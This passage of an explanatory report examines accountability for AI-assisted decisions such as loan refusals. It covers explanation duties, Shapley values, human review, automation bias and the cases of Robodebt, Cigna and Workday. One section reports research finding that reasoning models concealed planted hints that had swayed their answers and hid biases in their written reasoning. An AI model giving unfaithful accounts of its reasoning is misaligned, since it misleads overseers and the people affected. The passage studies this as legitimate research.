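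The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, which it later revised, was much more detailed. A deployer would have to state the principal reasons specifically, disclose any score that was among them, and identify inferences and the data behind them. It could cite "credit score and length of employment", for example, but not merely "internal standards or policies". A deployer would also not comply if it could not accurately explain why the system influenced the decision, so a lender could not use its model's opacity as an excuse.

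The draft was oddly lenient towards lenders, though. A creditor that already sends a refusal notice under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act would only have had to add instructions for getting further information and an explanation of the applicant's rights. It could have left out the AI's role, even though Colorado's statute accepts the federal notice only if it also meets the state's requirements, which include describing that role.

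### What a full answer covers

*Explaining decisions made with AI*, the 2020 guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the Alan Turing Institute, distinguishes six types of explanation. Applying them to the lender shows how much the phrase "credit score and length of employment" leaves out.

| Type of explanation | What the applicant would learn |
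|---|---|
| Rationale | Why the model scored her at 540 and why the officer refused |
| Responsibility | Who built the model, who made the decision and whom she can ask to review it |
| Data | What information about her the lender used, where it came from and what kind of data trained the model |
| Fairness | How the lender checks that the model and its officers treat people equitably |
| Safety and performance | How accurate the model is, and for whom it works less well |
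| Impact | What the refusal means for her and how the lender considered such effects |

The guidance leaves organisations to decide which types of explanation matter most in their setting. For this applicant, the most important would be safety and performance, because the provider's test report warned that the model's results were uncertain for people with less than two years in a job. That warning is her best argument, and none of the three legal duties plainly requires the lender to mention it.

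To keep the refusal letter short, the lender could limit it to the reasons, the data, the contact details and one sentence on any known weakness that applies to the applicant, and publish the rest of the six explanations.

### Reasons that sound right but are wrong

A lender can honestly give a specific reason that is false, because many explanation tools only infer a model's reasoning. They change the inputs, observe how the output changes, and summarise the pattern in a simpler form, which can mislead.

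Suppose the applicant's other details give her 600 points. The model subtracts 60 points if she has been in her job for under two years and her debt payments exceed 30% of her income, but subtracts nothing if only one is true. Both are true, so she scores 540.

One popular method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. It adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the change that each one makes. If the short employment history comes first, it changes nothing, and the debt then lowers the score by 60 points. If the debt comes first, the employment history lowers the score by 60. Each therefore averages 30 points. These figures add up correctly and divide the 60 points fairly. Paying down the debt would raise the applicant's score to 600, above the cut-off of 580. But if she reads that her debt lowered her score by 30 points, she will conclude that paying it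 down would raise her score only to 570, still below the cut-off.

The lender can avoid this error by rerunning the frozen model with her debt payments at 29% of income and reporting the result. This is close to what the EU court suggested. Its weakness is that several changes may each be enough, and the lender chooses which to mention. If it mentioned only the employment history, she would think she had to wait ten months, when she could have paid off a credit card instead.

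Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that any explanation simpler than the model itself must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model. For high-stakes decisions, she recommended using models that people can read directly. A lender with a readable points table, for example, would not need Shapley values to explain its decisions.

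The officer's reason may be no more reliable. In the blind trial described earlier, the recommendation changed the result in about 660 of 2,910 refusals. The officer in each of those cases could have sincerely written "short time in job" as the reason. If none of the notes mentions the recommendation, about 660 of them omit what changed the result.

Language models raise the problem in another form, because they produce fluent reasons for almost anything. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet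 mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, a 2025 paper by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, tested models without planted hints, which are artificial. They asked pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, and looked for models that argued for the same answer to both. The rates ranged from 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The lower rate is only partly reassuring, because the test catches models that contradict themselves but would miss one with a consistent, unstated bias.

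Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that kind of bias in a hiring task the same year. They gave language models realistic job descriptions and CVs, varying the details that suggested a candidate's race and sex. Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Karvonen reported that the models' written reasoning gave no sign of this bias. Someone reading the explanations one at a time would therefore have missed it, but the researchers found it by comparing interview rates.

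Developers have since replaced all of these models, and newer ones may do better or worse. In any case, it would be a mistake for the lender to ask a chatbot to explain a score that another model produced, because the chatbot has no access to the calculation and its explanation would be a guess based on the file. Once the lender has checked the reasons for a score, it could reasonably use a chatbot to put them into plainer English.

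### Whether accountability needs explanation at all

If explanations are so unreliable, perhaps a forum should ignore them and judge results. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London made a related argument about medicine, that well-tested accuracy should often matter more than an explanation of how an AI system works. He gave the example of aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. They were right to, because they had good evidence that it did.

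Applied to lending, the argument would roughly be that a regulator should compare refusal and repayment rates across groups, and that the lender should be strictly liable for wrong refusals, however plausible its explanation. The applicant would not have to understand a model to get her money. Cobbe and colleagues share part of this concern, objecting that explanations of models often leave the work of finding mistakes to the people least able to do it.

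Wrongly refused loans are harder to identify than a dent left by a delivery robot, because a borrower who is refused has no chance to show that they would have repaid. The lender could estimate how many good borrowers it refuses by granting loans to a random sample of the people it would otherwise turn down. Suppose the sample indicates that 20% of the 2,910 people it refuses each year, or 582, would have repaid in full, and that being refused costs each of them $500 in more expensive credit. Since nobody knows who the 582 are, the lender could divide their total loss of $291,000 equally among all 2,910, paying each person $100.

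This works well as an incentive because the lender bears the whole cost of its mistakes and so has good reason to buy a better model. It also requires no explanations. But a good borrower who lost $500 receives $100 and still has no loan, while four in five of the payments go to people the lender was right to refuse.

Results also can't reveal a mistake that only the applicant could spot. Suppose she has worked for the same firm for six years, but the 14 months on her form count only from her transfer to another branch. The lender could have excellent statistics and complete records and still have the wrong number. She could correct it with one old payslip, but she has no reason to send one unless somebody tells her that the length of her employment mattered.

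Statistics and strict liability could probably provide most of the accountability needed where harm is visible and money can repair it. People affected by decisions about loans, jobs and benefits also need to know which facts counted and what would have changed the result, though they don't need to know how a neural network arrived at its weights. A lender that compensated an applicant without giving any reasons would not have answered for its decision.

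### Two letters to the applicant

Many lenders would send something like this:

> Thank you for your application. An experienced member of our lending team has reviewed it carefully. Unfortunately, we cannot offer you a loan at this time because you did not meet our internal credit criteria. You are welcome to apply again in future.

Every sentence in the letter may be true. Under the Colorado draft, the applicant could rightly complain that the letter gives no reasons, but she can't dispute the decision itself. She doesn't know that a model was involved, which facts counted against her or whether they were correct. If she applies again next month with the same details, she will probably get the same letter.

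The lender could write this one from the record of 12 February:

> We refused your loan application on 12 February. A loan officer made the decision after seeing a computer model's recommendation to refuse. In our trial, such recommendations changed the result in about a quarter of refusals. The model gave you 540 points and recommends refusal below 580. You lost 60 points because you had been in your job for less than two years and your debt payments were more than 30% of your income. If either had been different, you would have scored 600. The model is less reliable for people who have been in their job for less than two years. The officer also read your bank statements. Her reasons were your short time in the job and how little you had left each month after paying your debts. We used these facts: 14 months in your job (from your application form), a monthly income of $3,000 (from your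 payslip) and monthly debt payments of $1,050 (from your credit agency). If any of this is wrong or incomplete, please reply to this letter. A different officer will look at your application without seeing the score, and can approve it. The head of lending, whose name and number are below, is responsible for our answer.

The applicant can now send the payslip that proves she has worked for the same firm for six years. If the figures are right, she can argue that the lender shouldn't rely on a score the lender admits is less reliable for people like her, or that the officer only repeated the model's two reasons. She also knows that reducing her debt payments below $900 a month would remove the recommendation to refuse, although an officer could still turn her down.

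She still can't tell whether the lender treats people with short employment histories worse than it should, because she would need figures for thousands of applicants. She also can't check whether the letter is true. The Austrian customer also received a score, with a brief statement about weighting, which an Austrian court found insufficient. The evidence that the score didn't match the real profile came out only because that customer complained to a regulator and then went to court.

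## When human review supports accountability and when it shifts blame

The lender's letter offers the applicant a review by a second officer. The first officer reviewed the model's recommendation and followed it. Whether a second review is worth requesting depends on what the new officer can see and do that the first could not.

### Review before a decision and after a complaint

Review before a decision takes effect covers everyone. At the lender, an officer looks at each of the 3,000 recommendations to refuse, and she can stop a mistake before anyone is wrongly refused a loan. But the applicant has had no chance to tell her why the recommendation might be wrong. Review after a complaint starts with the applicant's objection and any new evidence, such as the payslip that proves six years with one firm. But it reaches only the people who ask, and it may come too late for someone who needed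 the money in February.

Both kinds of review take time. The reviewer also needs information beyond the AI output, because an officer who sees only a score of 540 can do little except agree with it. She must know how to assess credit and where the model performs poorly, and she needs the authority to change the result.

Finally, disagreeing with the model must be no riskier or harder for the officer than agreeing with it. A lender can easily break this condition without noticing. If an officer overrides the model and the borrower defaults, her manager will ask her about the loan, but if she follows the model and refuses a good applicant, nobody finds out that the refusal was a mistake. A cautious officer will therefore tend to agree with the model even if the lender has never punished anyone for disagreeing. Some organisations make disagreeing harder still by requiring a written justification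 and a supervisor's approval for each override. The lender could instead ask for a written reason whichever way the officer decides.

After a complaint, the reviewer should also be someone with no stake in the first decision. To reverse the decision, the original officer would have to admit a mistake, and someone who works for her might not want to point one out.

### Cigna's medical reviewers

The American health insurer Cigna had reviewers with medical training and the authority to approve claims. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how they worked. A system called PxDx checked whether Cigna covered the procedure for the diagnosis on the claim. If not, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign off denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours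 in total. At the same pace, the lender's officers would review a year's 3,000 recommendations in an hour.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx simply sorted claims by code, without AI, and sped up payments to doctors for common, low-cost procedures. It also said that the review took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care.

The last point is fair, although a patient who has had the test may still get the bill. If PxDx only does simple sorting, that would explain the speed, but it also suggests that the doctors added very little. If matching codes was enough to settle a claim, Cigna could have defended the matching rule openly. When a doctor approves a denial, the patient is led to think that a doctor considered her case. This problem is the same whether or not the software counts as AI.

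### What the law requires of reviewers

The main laws on AI-supported decisions don't set a minimum time for a review. The EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider and the deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose qualified overseers with real authority and give them the support they need.

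Neither article requires an officer to examine every file or gives the applicant a right to a second review. The GDPR gives people a right to human intervention, but only after a solely automated decision.

In California, as Zweifel-Keegan explains, a business must either let people opt out of the automated process and use an alternative, or let them appeal afterwards to a person who can overturn the decision. Some tools that only assess a candidate's ability for a job or a course are exempt. California's rules cover only decisions made without human involvement, so an applicant whose officer properly studied her file gets neither option. Colorado's law can have a similar effect, because a lender that rebuts the presumption of influence doesn't owe her a review. In both states, good evidence of a first review can remove the right to a second, which is reasonable only if first reviews catch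 most mistakes.

The August draft of Colorado's rules (Colorado Attorney General, 2026) contains the most detailed standards. Where feasible, the reviewer must be someone who did not make the original decision and doesn't work for the person who did. She needs training in the subject and in what the system considers. Senior managers may not steer her decision, and the company must protect her from retaliation. Automated decision-making technology may not assist in the review.

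The draft also requires the company to suspend the adverse decision during the review where possible. The company has ten days to acknowledge the applicant's request and 45 to complete the review, and it must give reasons specific to her evidence. It must keep a record of who reviewed the case, when, with what evidence, and why that person confirmed or changed the result.

By October this part of the draft had become Rule 8.7, and Crenshaw objected on behalf of the Chamber of Commerce that the rule was still more prescriptive than the statute. The Chamber reads the statute as requiring only a trained reviewer with the authority to override the decision. That reading seems incomplete, because the August draft cites the same statute for a duty to consider relevant, available primary evidence, meaning the underlying documents rather than the system's output.

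The Chamber's complaint is stronger against some provisions than others. The rules on independence and retaliation provide conditions that any review needs, and the records would take a few minutes to complete. The ban on automated help is harder to judge. It prevents a second score from swaying the reviewer, but depending on how the state interprets it, it might also rule out a harmless program that checks a payslip against an application form. Companies have some leeway because the statute requires a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the draft, what counts as commercially reasonable depends on factors such as the harm to the person, the cost of the review and the size of the company, and the company has to prove its case.

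The draft is surprisingly lenient about what a reviewer must examine. In its example, a shopper applies for a store credit card and gets an automated refusal. The reviewer confirms that the system worked properly and that the shopper's credit score was below the threshold, but doesn't have to look at any underlying evidence. If the loan applicant merely asked for a review, the lender could try to treat her the same way, because the model did what its designers intended. If she instead wrote that the form recorded the wrong length of employment, the draft would expect the reviewer to consider her payslip. EPIC, an American privacy group, criticised the state's draft rules from the opposite side to the Chamber, arguing that companies could use some of the provisions to evade responsibility.

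### How well people catch an AI's mistakes

All these standards assume that a reviewer in the right conditions will notice when the AI is wrong. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world and found little evidence for this assumption. Twenty of them restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining "meaningful" precisely. Britain, California and Colorado have since written definitions or tests, so the criticism about missing definitions is now somewhat out of date.

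Green mainly objects that the measures usually meant to make human review meaningful don't work very well. Many reviewers already have the authority to override recommendations, but they often use that authority badly. Judges in several American jurisdictions regularly overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Explanations sometimes make people trust wrong advice more.

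However, Green cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the AI's suggestion has also helped in some experiments. The lender could have officers record a provisional decision before the score appears.

A reviewer is useful only if she follows good advice more often than bad advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre by having 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI or one programmed to be fair. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases whether or not it was biased. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair AI, but their own prejudices still had an effect.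 In interviews afterwards, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

If each decision was a choice between two people, participants would have agreed with the AI half the time by chance, so the 55% does not show strong deference. An early account of the experiment by the EU Policy Lab (2024), part of the Commission, said participants "largely ignored" the advice. The EU Policy Lab (2025) later concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Both can be true, because people may pay little attention to an AI and still fail to tell when it is biased.

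A 2025 experiment at the University of Washington found much stronger deference. In it, 528 people recruited online chose three of five job candidates to interview, first without AI and then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, a trade magazine article, notes that the four qualified candidates had equal credentials and that names and affiliations signalled their race. When the AI strongly favoured one group, participants favoured the same group up to 90% of the time. Norton (2026), in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, gives the same figure, although the participants were members of the public rather than recruiters.

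The candidates' equal credentials probably explain part of the difference from the European result. If two candidates are equally good, following the AI is a reasonable way to choose and there is no mistake to find in either file, so the bias is visible only across many choices. The lender's officers have the same problem with short employment histories, because each refusal may look defensible by itself.

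Expertise doesn't solve this either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the rest. The trial was small and used written cases, and doctors with real patients might be more careful or more rushed.

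Practice may do little to help people disregard poor algorithmic advice. In an experiment that researchers describe in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to do so even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The researchers argue that the AI Act should require companies to test human oversight. That seems right, because published results vary too much for a particular lender to infer from them how well its own officers judge such advice.

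### Measuring and reducing the lender's errors

Suppose that 150 of the 3,000 recommendations to refuse are wrong, meaning that the lender's credit policy, applied to the correct facts, clearly called for a loan. This excludes borderline cases where the policy allowed either answer, and people who would have repaid but looked like bad risks. An officer handling ten refusal recommendations a week would see a wrong one about every two weeks, which is so rare that it is hard to stay alert for it.

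The lender can measure how many wrong recommendations its officers catch by mixing test files, which are applications with a known right answer, into their ordinary work. A test file might include a payslip that contradicts the start date on the form. Officers don't know which files are tests, and their decisions on them affect nobody. Out of 100 test files with a wrong recommendation, they catch 40.

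If the officers do equally well on real files, they will correct 60 of the 150 wrong recommendations and leave 90 wrong refusals in place. Their 90 departures from the model would then be the 60 corrections and 30 other approvals. With only 100 test files, the true catch rate could be between about 30% and 50%, which would leave 75 to 105 wrong refusals. The estimate also depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. Some test files should contain correct recommendations, because otherwise an officer who overrode everything would get a perfect score.

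The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argued in July that a person's practical ability and authority to override an output matter, not how often she does. The override rate is a poor measure, but authority alone doesn't show that anyone is catching mistakes, since the lender's officers have full authority and still miss 60% of them.

Review on request can miss most wrong refusals. If 10% of the 2,910 refused applicants ask for it, the lender reviews 291 cases. If wrongly refused applicants are no more likely to ask than anyone else, the reviewer sees only about nine of the 90 wrong refusals, and even a perfect reviewer would leave the other 81 in place. If a letter with specific reasons led 30% of the wrongly refused applicants to ask, the reviewer would see 27 of their cases.

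The lender could instead check refusals without waiting for complaints. The table compares some options. It assumes that a reviewer who spends an hour on a file catches 80% of errors, and that giving officers ten more minutes per file would raise their catch rate from 40% to 60%. Both figures are guesses that the lender could check with test files.

| Arrangement | Wrong recommendations corrected, out of 150 | Wrong refusals left | Extra staff hours |
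|---|---|---|---|
| Officers as now | 60 | 90 | None |
| Plus an hour's review for the 10% who ask | 67 | 83 | 291 |
| Plus an hour's re-check of a random 10% of refusals | 67 | 83 | 291 |
| Ten more minutes on each of the 3,000 files, with no later review | 90 | 60 | 500 |
| Officers as now, plus an hour's re-check of all 400 refusals of people with short employment histories, if these include half the errors | 96 | 54 | 400 |

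The random re-check corrects no more errors than review on request, but it reaches people who would never complain and lets the lender estimate how common mistakes are. If the reviewers found seven errors in 291 files, the lender could estimate that there were about 90 in total, after allowing for those the reviewers missed, though the true number could be anywhere from about 35 to 180. The reviewers might also notice that three or four of the seven applicants had short employment histories. That would be too few to prove a pattern but enough to justify looking at more such cases, which is the last option in the table.

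Fixing the model might be better than any of these. If the provider corrected the model's treatment of short employment histories and that halved the wrong recommendations, 75 would remain. Officers would catch 30 of them at their present rate, leaving 45 wrong refusals with no extra hours of review. This supports Green's view that an organisation should improve or abandon an algorithm it doesn't trust, rather than rely on people to correct it. Green would also require public agencies to show evidence that their human oversight works, and to get public approval, before they use an algorithm. A private lender could at least run the test files before it sends out any refusals.

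Human review would still matter after the fix, because no improvement to the model would have corrected the 14 months on the applicant's form.

### Making reviewers answer for their work

Officers might catch more than 40% of errors if they expected to have to defend their decisions. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this idea in 2000 with students doing a simulated flight task with an automated monitoring aid. The aid sometimes failed to report a problem, so a student who relied on it might do nothing (an error of omission). It also sometimes gave a wrong instruction, which a student might follow even though other instruments contradicted it (an error of commission). Students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these errors.

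The result may not carry over to experienced staff. In a 1998 study of 25 airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability from outside made no difference. The pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. These studies were small and tested flight tasks more than 25 years ago, and a loan officer usually has minutes rather than seconds to decide. The findings still give the lender some reason to hold officers accountable and to make sure the officers accept the arrangement as fair.

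The lender also has to choose whether to judge an officer by how her decisions turned out (outcome accountability) or by how she reached them (process accountability). In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more carefully when they know in advance that they will have to explain their process to a well-informed audience whose opinion they don't know. People who answer only for outcomes are more inclined to defend what they have already done.

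Later evidence, published in 2017, complicates this. Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than 1,000 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters who answered for outcomes were more accurate than those who answered for their process, and the gap grew over time. Process accountability was better at getting people to share useful knowledge. Forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered for process alone.

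Forecasters eventually find out whether they were right, but a loan officer finds out only about the loans she approved. If the lender judged her on outcomes alone, it would mostly be counting defaults, and she could improve her record by refusing more people. Process accountability therefore suits refusals better. Each month, the lender could pick a few of her refusals and ask her to explain them to a senior underwriter who hasn't revealed what he thinks of them. The test files would also let the lender measure outcomes by counting wrong refusals as well as bad loans. Giving officers their results would provide some of the feedback the forecasters had.

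None of this is likely to work if the lender also pays officers by the number of files they complete.

### The moral crumple zone

Accountability can also fall on a reviewer who had little chance of preventing the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame for its failure, protecting the technology and the organisation that built it.

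One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it had closed. They made the accident worse by cutting back the emergency cooling water, and much of the early blame fell on them. But they were acting on misleading information from a control room that other people had designed.

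Green describes a more recent example, in which Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the technology blamed the people who had used it. Although the police chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time, he blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

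The detective could have investigated more carefully, and Green accepts this. Elish's idea still allows for blaming operators, but it also gives us a reason to ask who chose the system, who knew how often it failed, and who decided how much time and information the operator would have. In Detroit, those questions lead to the police leadership and the suppliers.

Human review policies make this sort of blame easier to shift. Green points out that an organisation can praise an algorithm as more accurate than its staff, then tell critics that staff check everything it does. The lender could likewise advertise fast, consistent decisions, then respond to a wrong refusal by disciplining the officer who confirmed it.

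Suppose each of the lender's six officers handles 500 refusal recommendations a year. About 25 of these are wrong, and the officer catches 10 and misses 15. A newspaper reports one of the missed mistakes, and the lender gives the officer who missed it a formal warning. But the lender's own tests had already shown that a typical officer would miss 15 a year under the same conditions. If the lender dismissed her, her replacement would probably miss about as many.

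The lender can also use the test files to identify when the officer should take some of the blame. If her five colleagues catch about 45% of planted errors and she catches 15%, with the same workload and training, it is reasonable to ask her why. If all six catch about 40%, the head of lending should explain the result, because she set the workload and knew the catch rates. The applicant's refusal might be one of the 15. The officer would still have to explain why she didn't question the 14 months, and the head of lending would have to explain why the lender relied on a check that misses most mistakes.

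## What happens when a forum demands an answer

The applicant sends the lender her payslip. Suppose the second officer overlooks it and confirms the refusal. The officer and the head of lending both have something to explain, but so far only the lender can ask them to. The applicant needs a forum outside the lender, and her choice of forum affects what evidence she will see and what remedy she can get.

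| Forum | Who can start the process | What evidence it can compel | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal board or committee | The board or a manager; an outsider can only write in | Whatever the organisation holds, plus anything its contracts let it demand from the provider | A new decision, a refund, discipline, or an end to the use of the model |
| Ombudsman | The person affected, usually for free and after complaining to the organisation | Usually the organisation's file on the case | Often nothing binding, though some can make binding awards |
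| Regulator | The regulator, often after complaints | Documents and interviews, sometimes inspections | Fines, changes in practice, sometimes redress |
| Court or tribunal | Anyone with a legal claim, often at considerable cost | Documents and testimony relevant to that claim | Damages, declarations, sometimes orders to act or stop |
| Public inquiry | A government or parliament | With statutory powers, almost anything about the whole episode | Nothing; it reports and recommends |

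An ombudsman is probably the applicant's best first choice. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, for example, is free for complainants, and its decisions bind a firm if the customer accepts them. But an ombudsman who sees only one file may change 14 months to six years in that file and never learn that the model underrates hundreds of other people. A regulator could find that out, but the applicant can't make it investigate.

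### A chatbot and a small claim

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website said that Moffatt could travel first and apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The page it linked to ruled out applications after travel. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

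Moffatt supplied most of the information, including a screenshot of the chat. The airline didn't say what kind of chatbot it used, and it relied on contract terms without producing them. Without giving a reason, it also argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents or representatives said, "including a chatbot". Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

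Explanation was the step that failed, but the failure hurt the airline, not Moffatt. When a party withholds relevant evidence without a good reason, an adjudicator may assume that the evidence would not have helped that party. Air Canada knew what the bereavement fare had been and didn't disclose it, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure of about C$380 each way. He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, a total of C$812.02, within 14 days.

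The case was easier than most. The chatbot gave out wrong information but made no decision, and Moffatt could save a screenshot of the mistake, whereas someone refused by a scoring model has no screenshot of the calculation. The chat also took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may well have used scripted answers.

### Two benefits scandals

Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on income averaging, not a learning model. It took a person's annual income from the tax office and spread it evenly over the year. Someone might have earned A$26,000 in the first six months of a year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging would turn this into A$1,000 every fortnight, so the person would appear to have concealed earnings and to owe money back.

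Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* (Mortgage Business). It recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them (The New Daily, 2023).

Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points to numerous tribunal decisions that rejected income averaging and several inquiries by oversight agencies, none of which ended the Robodebt scheme. Each tribunal decision at this level settled only one person's debt and was not public. The government could lose a case, cancel that debt, decline to appeal and keep pursuing everyone else's. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, but the Royal Commission later found that officials had misled his office.

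So accountability failed on both information and consequences. Each ruling affected only the person who brought the case, and the body that could examine the whole scheme didn't get all the facts. The scheme ended only after the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court in November 2019. A class action settlement followed in 2020, which The New Daily puts at A$1.2 billion, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

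The Royal Commission had much stronger powers to gather evidence. It issued 380 formal notices demanding information or documents, received more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). It concluded that the scheme broke the income rules in the Social Security Act, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) summarises. But it reported in July 2023, more than three years after the scheme had ended, and could only make recommendations.

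In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a learning model from 2013 to select applications for checking. An official then examined the selected applications without being told why the model had rated them as risky. In 2020 the Dutch data protection regulator found that the model had used nationality as a risk indicator.

The model was only part of the problem. Under the authority's reading of the law, parents who couldn't document a small part of their own contribution had to repay the whole allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. Officials applied that rule, and it would have ruined families even if the model had chosen them at random.

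Parents who appealed sometimes received files with much of the text blacked out, and the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Both the information and the judgement were inadequate. In 2017 the National Ombudsman had unsuccessfully called on the tax authority to compensate about 230 families. A parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, finally established in December 2020 how ministers, officials, parliament and the courts had each contributed. The government resigned the next month. It promised recognised victims at least €30,000 each, and the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021.

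Both scandals suggest that a forum that can rule only on the case before it can leave a faulty system running for years. Neither depended on a sophisticated model, so a law that covered only machine learning would not have applied to Robodebt.

### Two lawsuits without a judgement

Derek Mobley applied for jobs at many companies that used screening software from Workday, a business software company, and was repeatedly rejected. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability. The tools include a feature that rates how well an applicant's skills match a job. Workday argued that some tools may train on each employer's own workforce and so affect applicants differently.

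In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claim to go ahead for a nationwide group of applicants over 40. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), the court treated the use of Workday's recommendation system as a single policy. Applicants had different qualifications, but they all allegedly were "denied the right to compete on equal footing with other candidates". The standard for provisional approval was low, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes, and the court has not found that the tools discriminated.

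The difficulty here is obtaining information. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes an order of 29 May 2026 that kept Workday's bias tests from the plaintiffs. Workday's lawyers had selected the test data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the tests. The plaintiffs argued that Workday had lost the privilege by advertising that it tests for bias, but the court held that mentioning the tests was not enough. Some of Workday's customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for applicant data, but the court also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain it on demand.

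The court did order Workday to produce demographic reports on its own workforce, because the company hires with the same tools. In July 2026 the court refused to let Workday appeal early on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Three years after Mobley sued, his side still has neither the tests nor the data that would best show whether he is right.

A judge has ordered UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, to hand over documents in a lawsuit brought by older patients, or the estates of patients, whose insurance stopped paying for care after serious illness or injury. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) sets out their allegations. A program called nH Predict compared each patient with similar past patients to estimate how much care they needed, and the company allegedly used the estimate in place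 of a doctor's judgement. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports the company's reply that medical directors make the decisions. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports the order and adds that Optum, another part of the group, says the technology is not generative AI. It is a prediction tool, but how far it learns from data is not publicly settled.

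Patients normally have to complete a four-stage appeals process before suing. The court waived this requirement because, according to the allegations, completing the process was almost impossible. The company allegedly issued a new denial when a patient won an early appeal and paid when an appeal got near the end, so that no case reached a judge. In Robodebt, too, conceding individual cases protected the general practice.

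The plaintiffs also say that over 90% of the denials patients appeal are reversed. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, explains that the widely repeated claim that the program has a 90% error rate comes from this figure, and that only about 0.2% of patients allegedly appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and about 180 reversals. The other 99,800 patients may have had weaker cases, or they may have been too ill to appeal. The reversal rate is a good reason to investigate, but it can't show how many of the 100,000 denials were wrong.

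Federal law blocked five of the seven claims. The survivors were breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, because the company's insurance documents said that its clinical staff and physicians make the decisions. This narrow promise then determined what evidence the plaintiffs could get. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the judge required the company to hand over:

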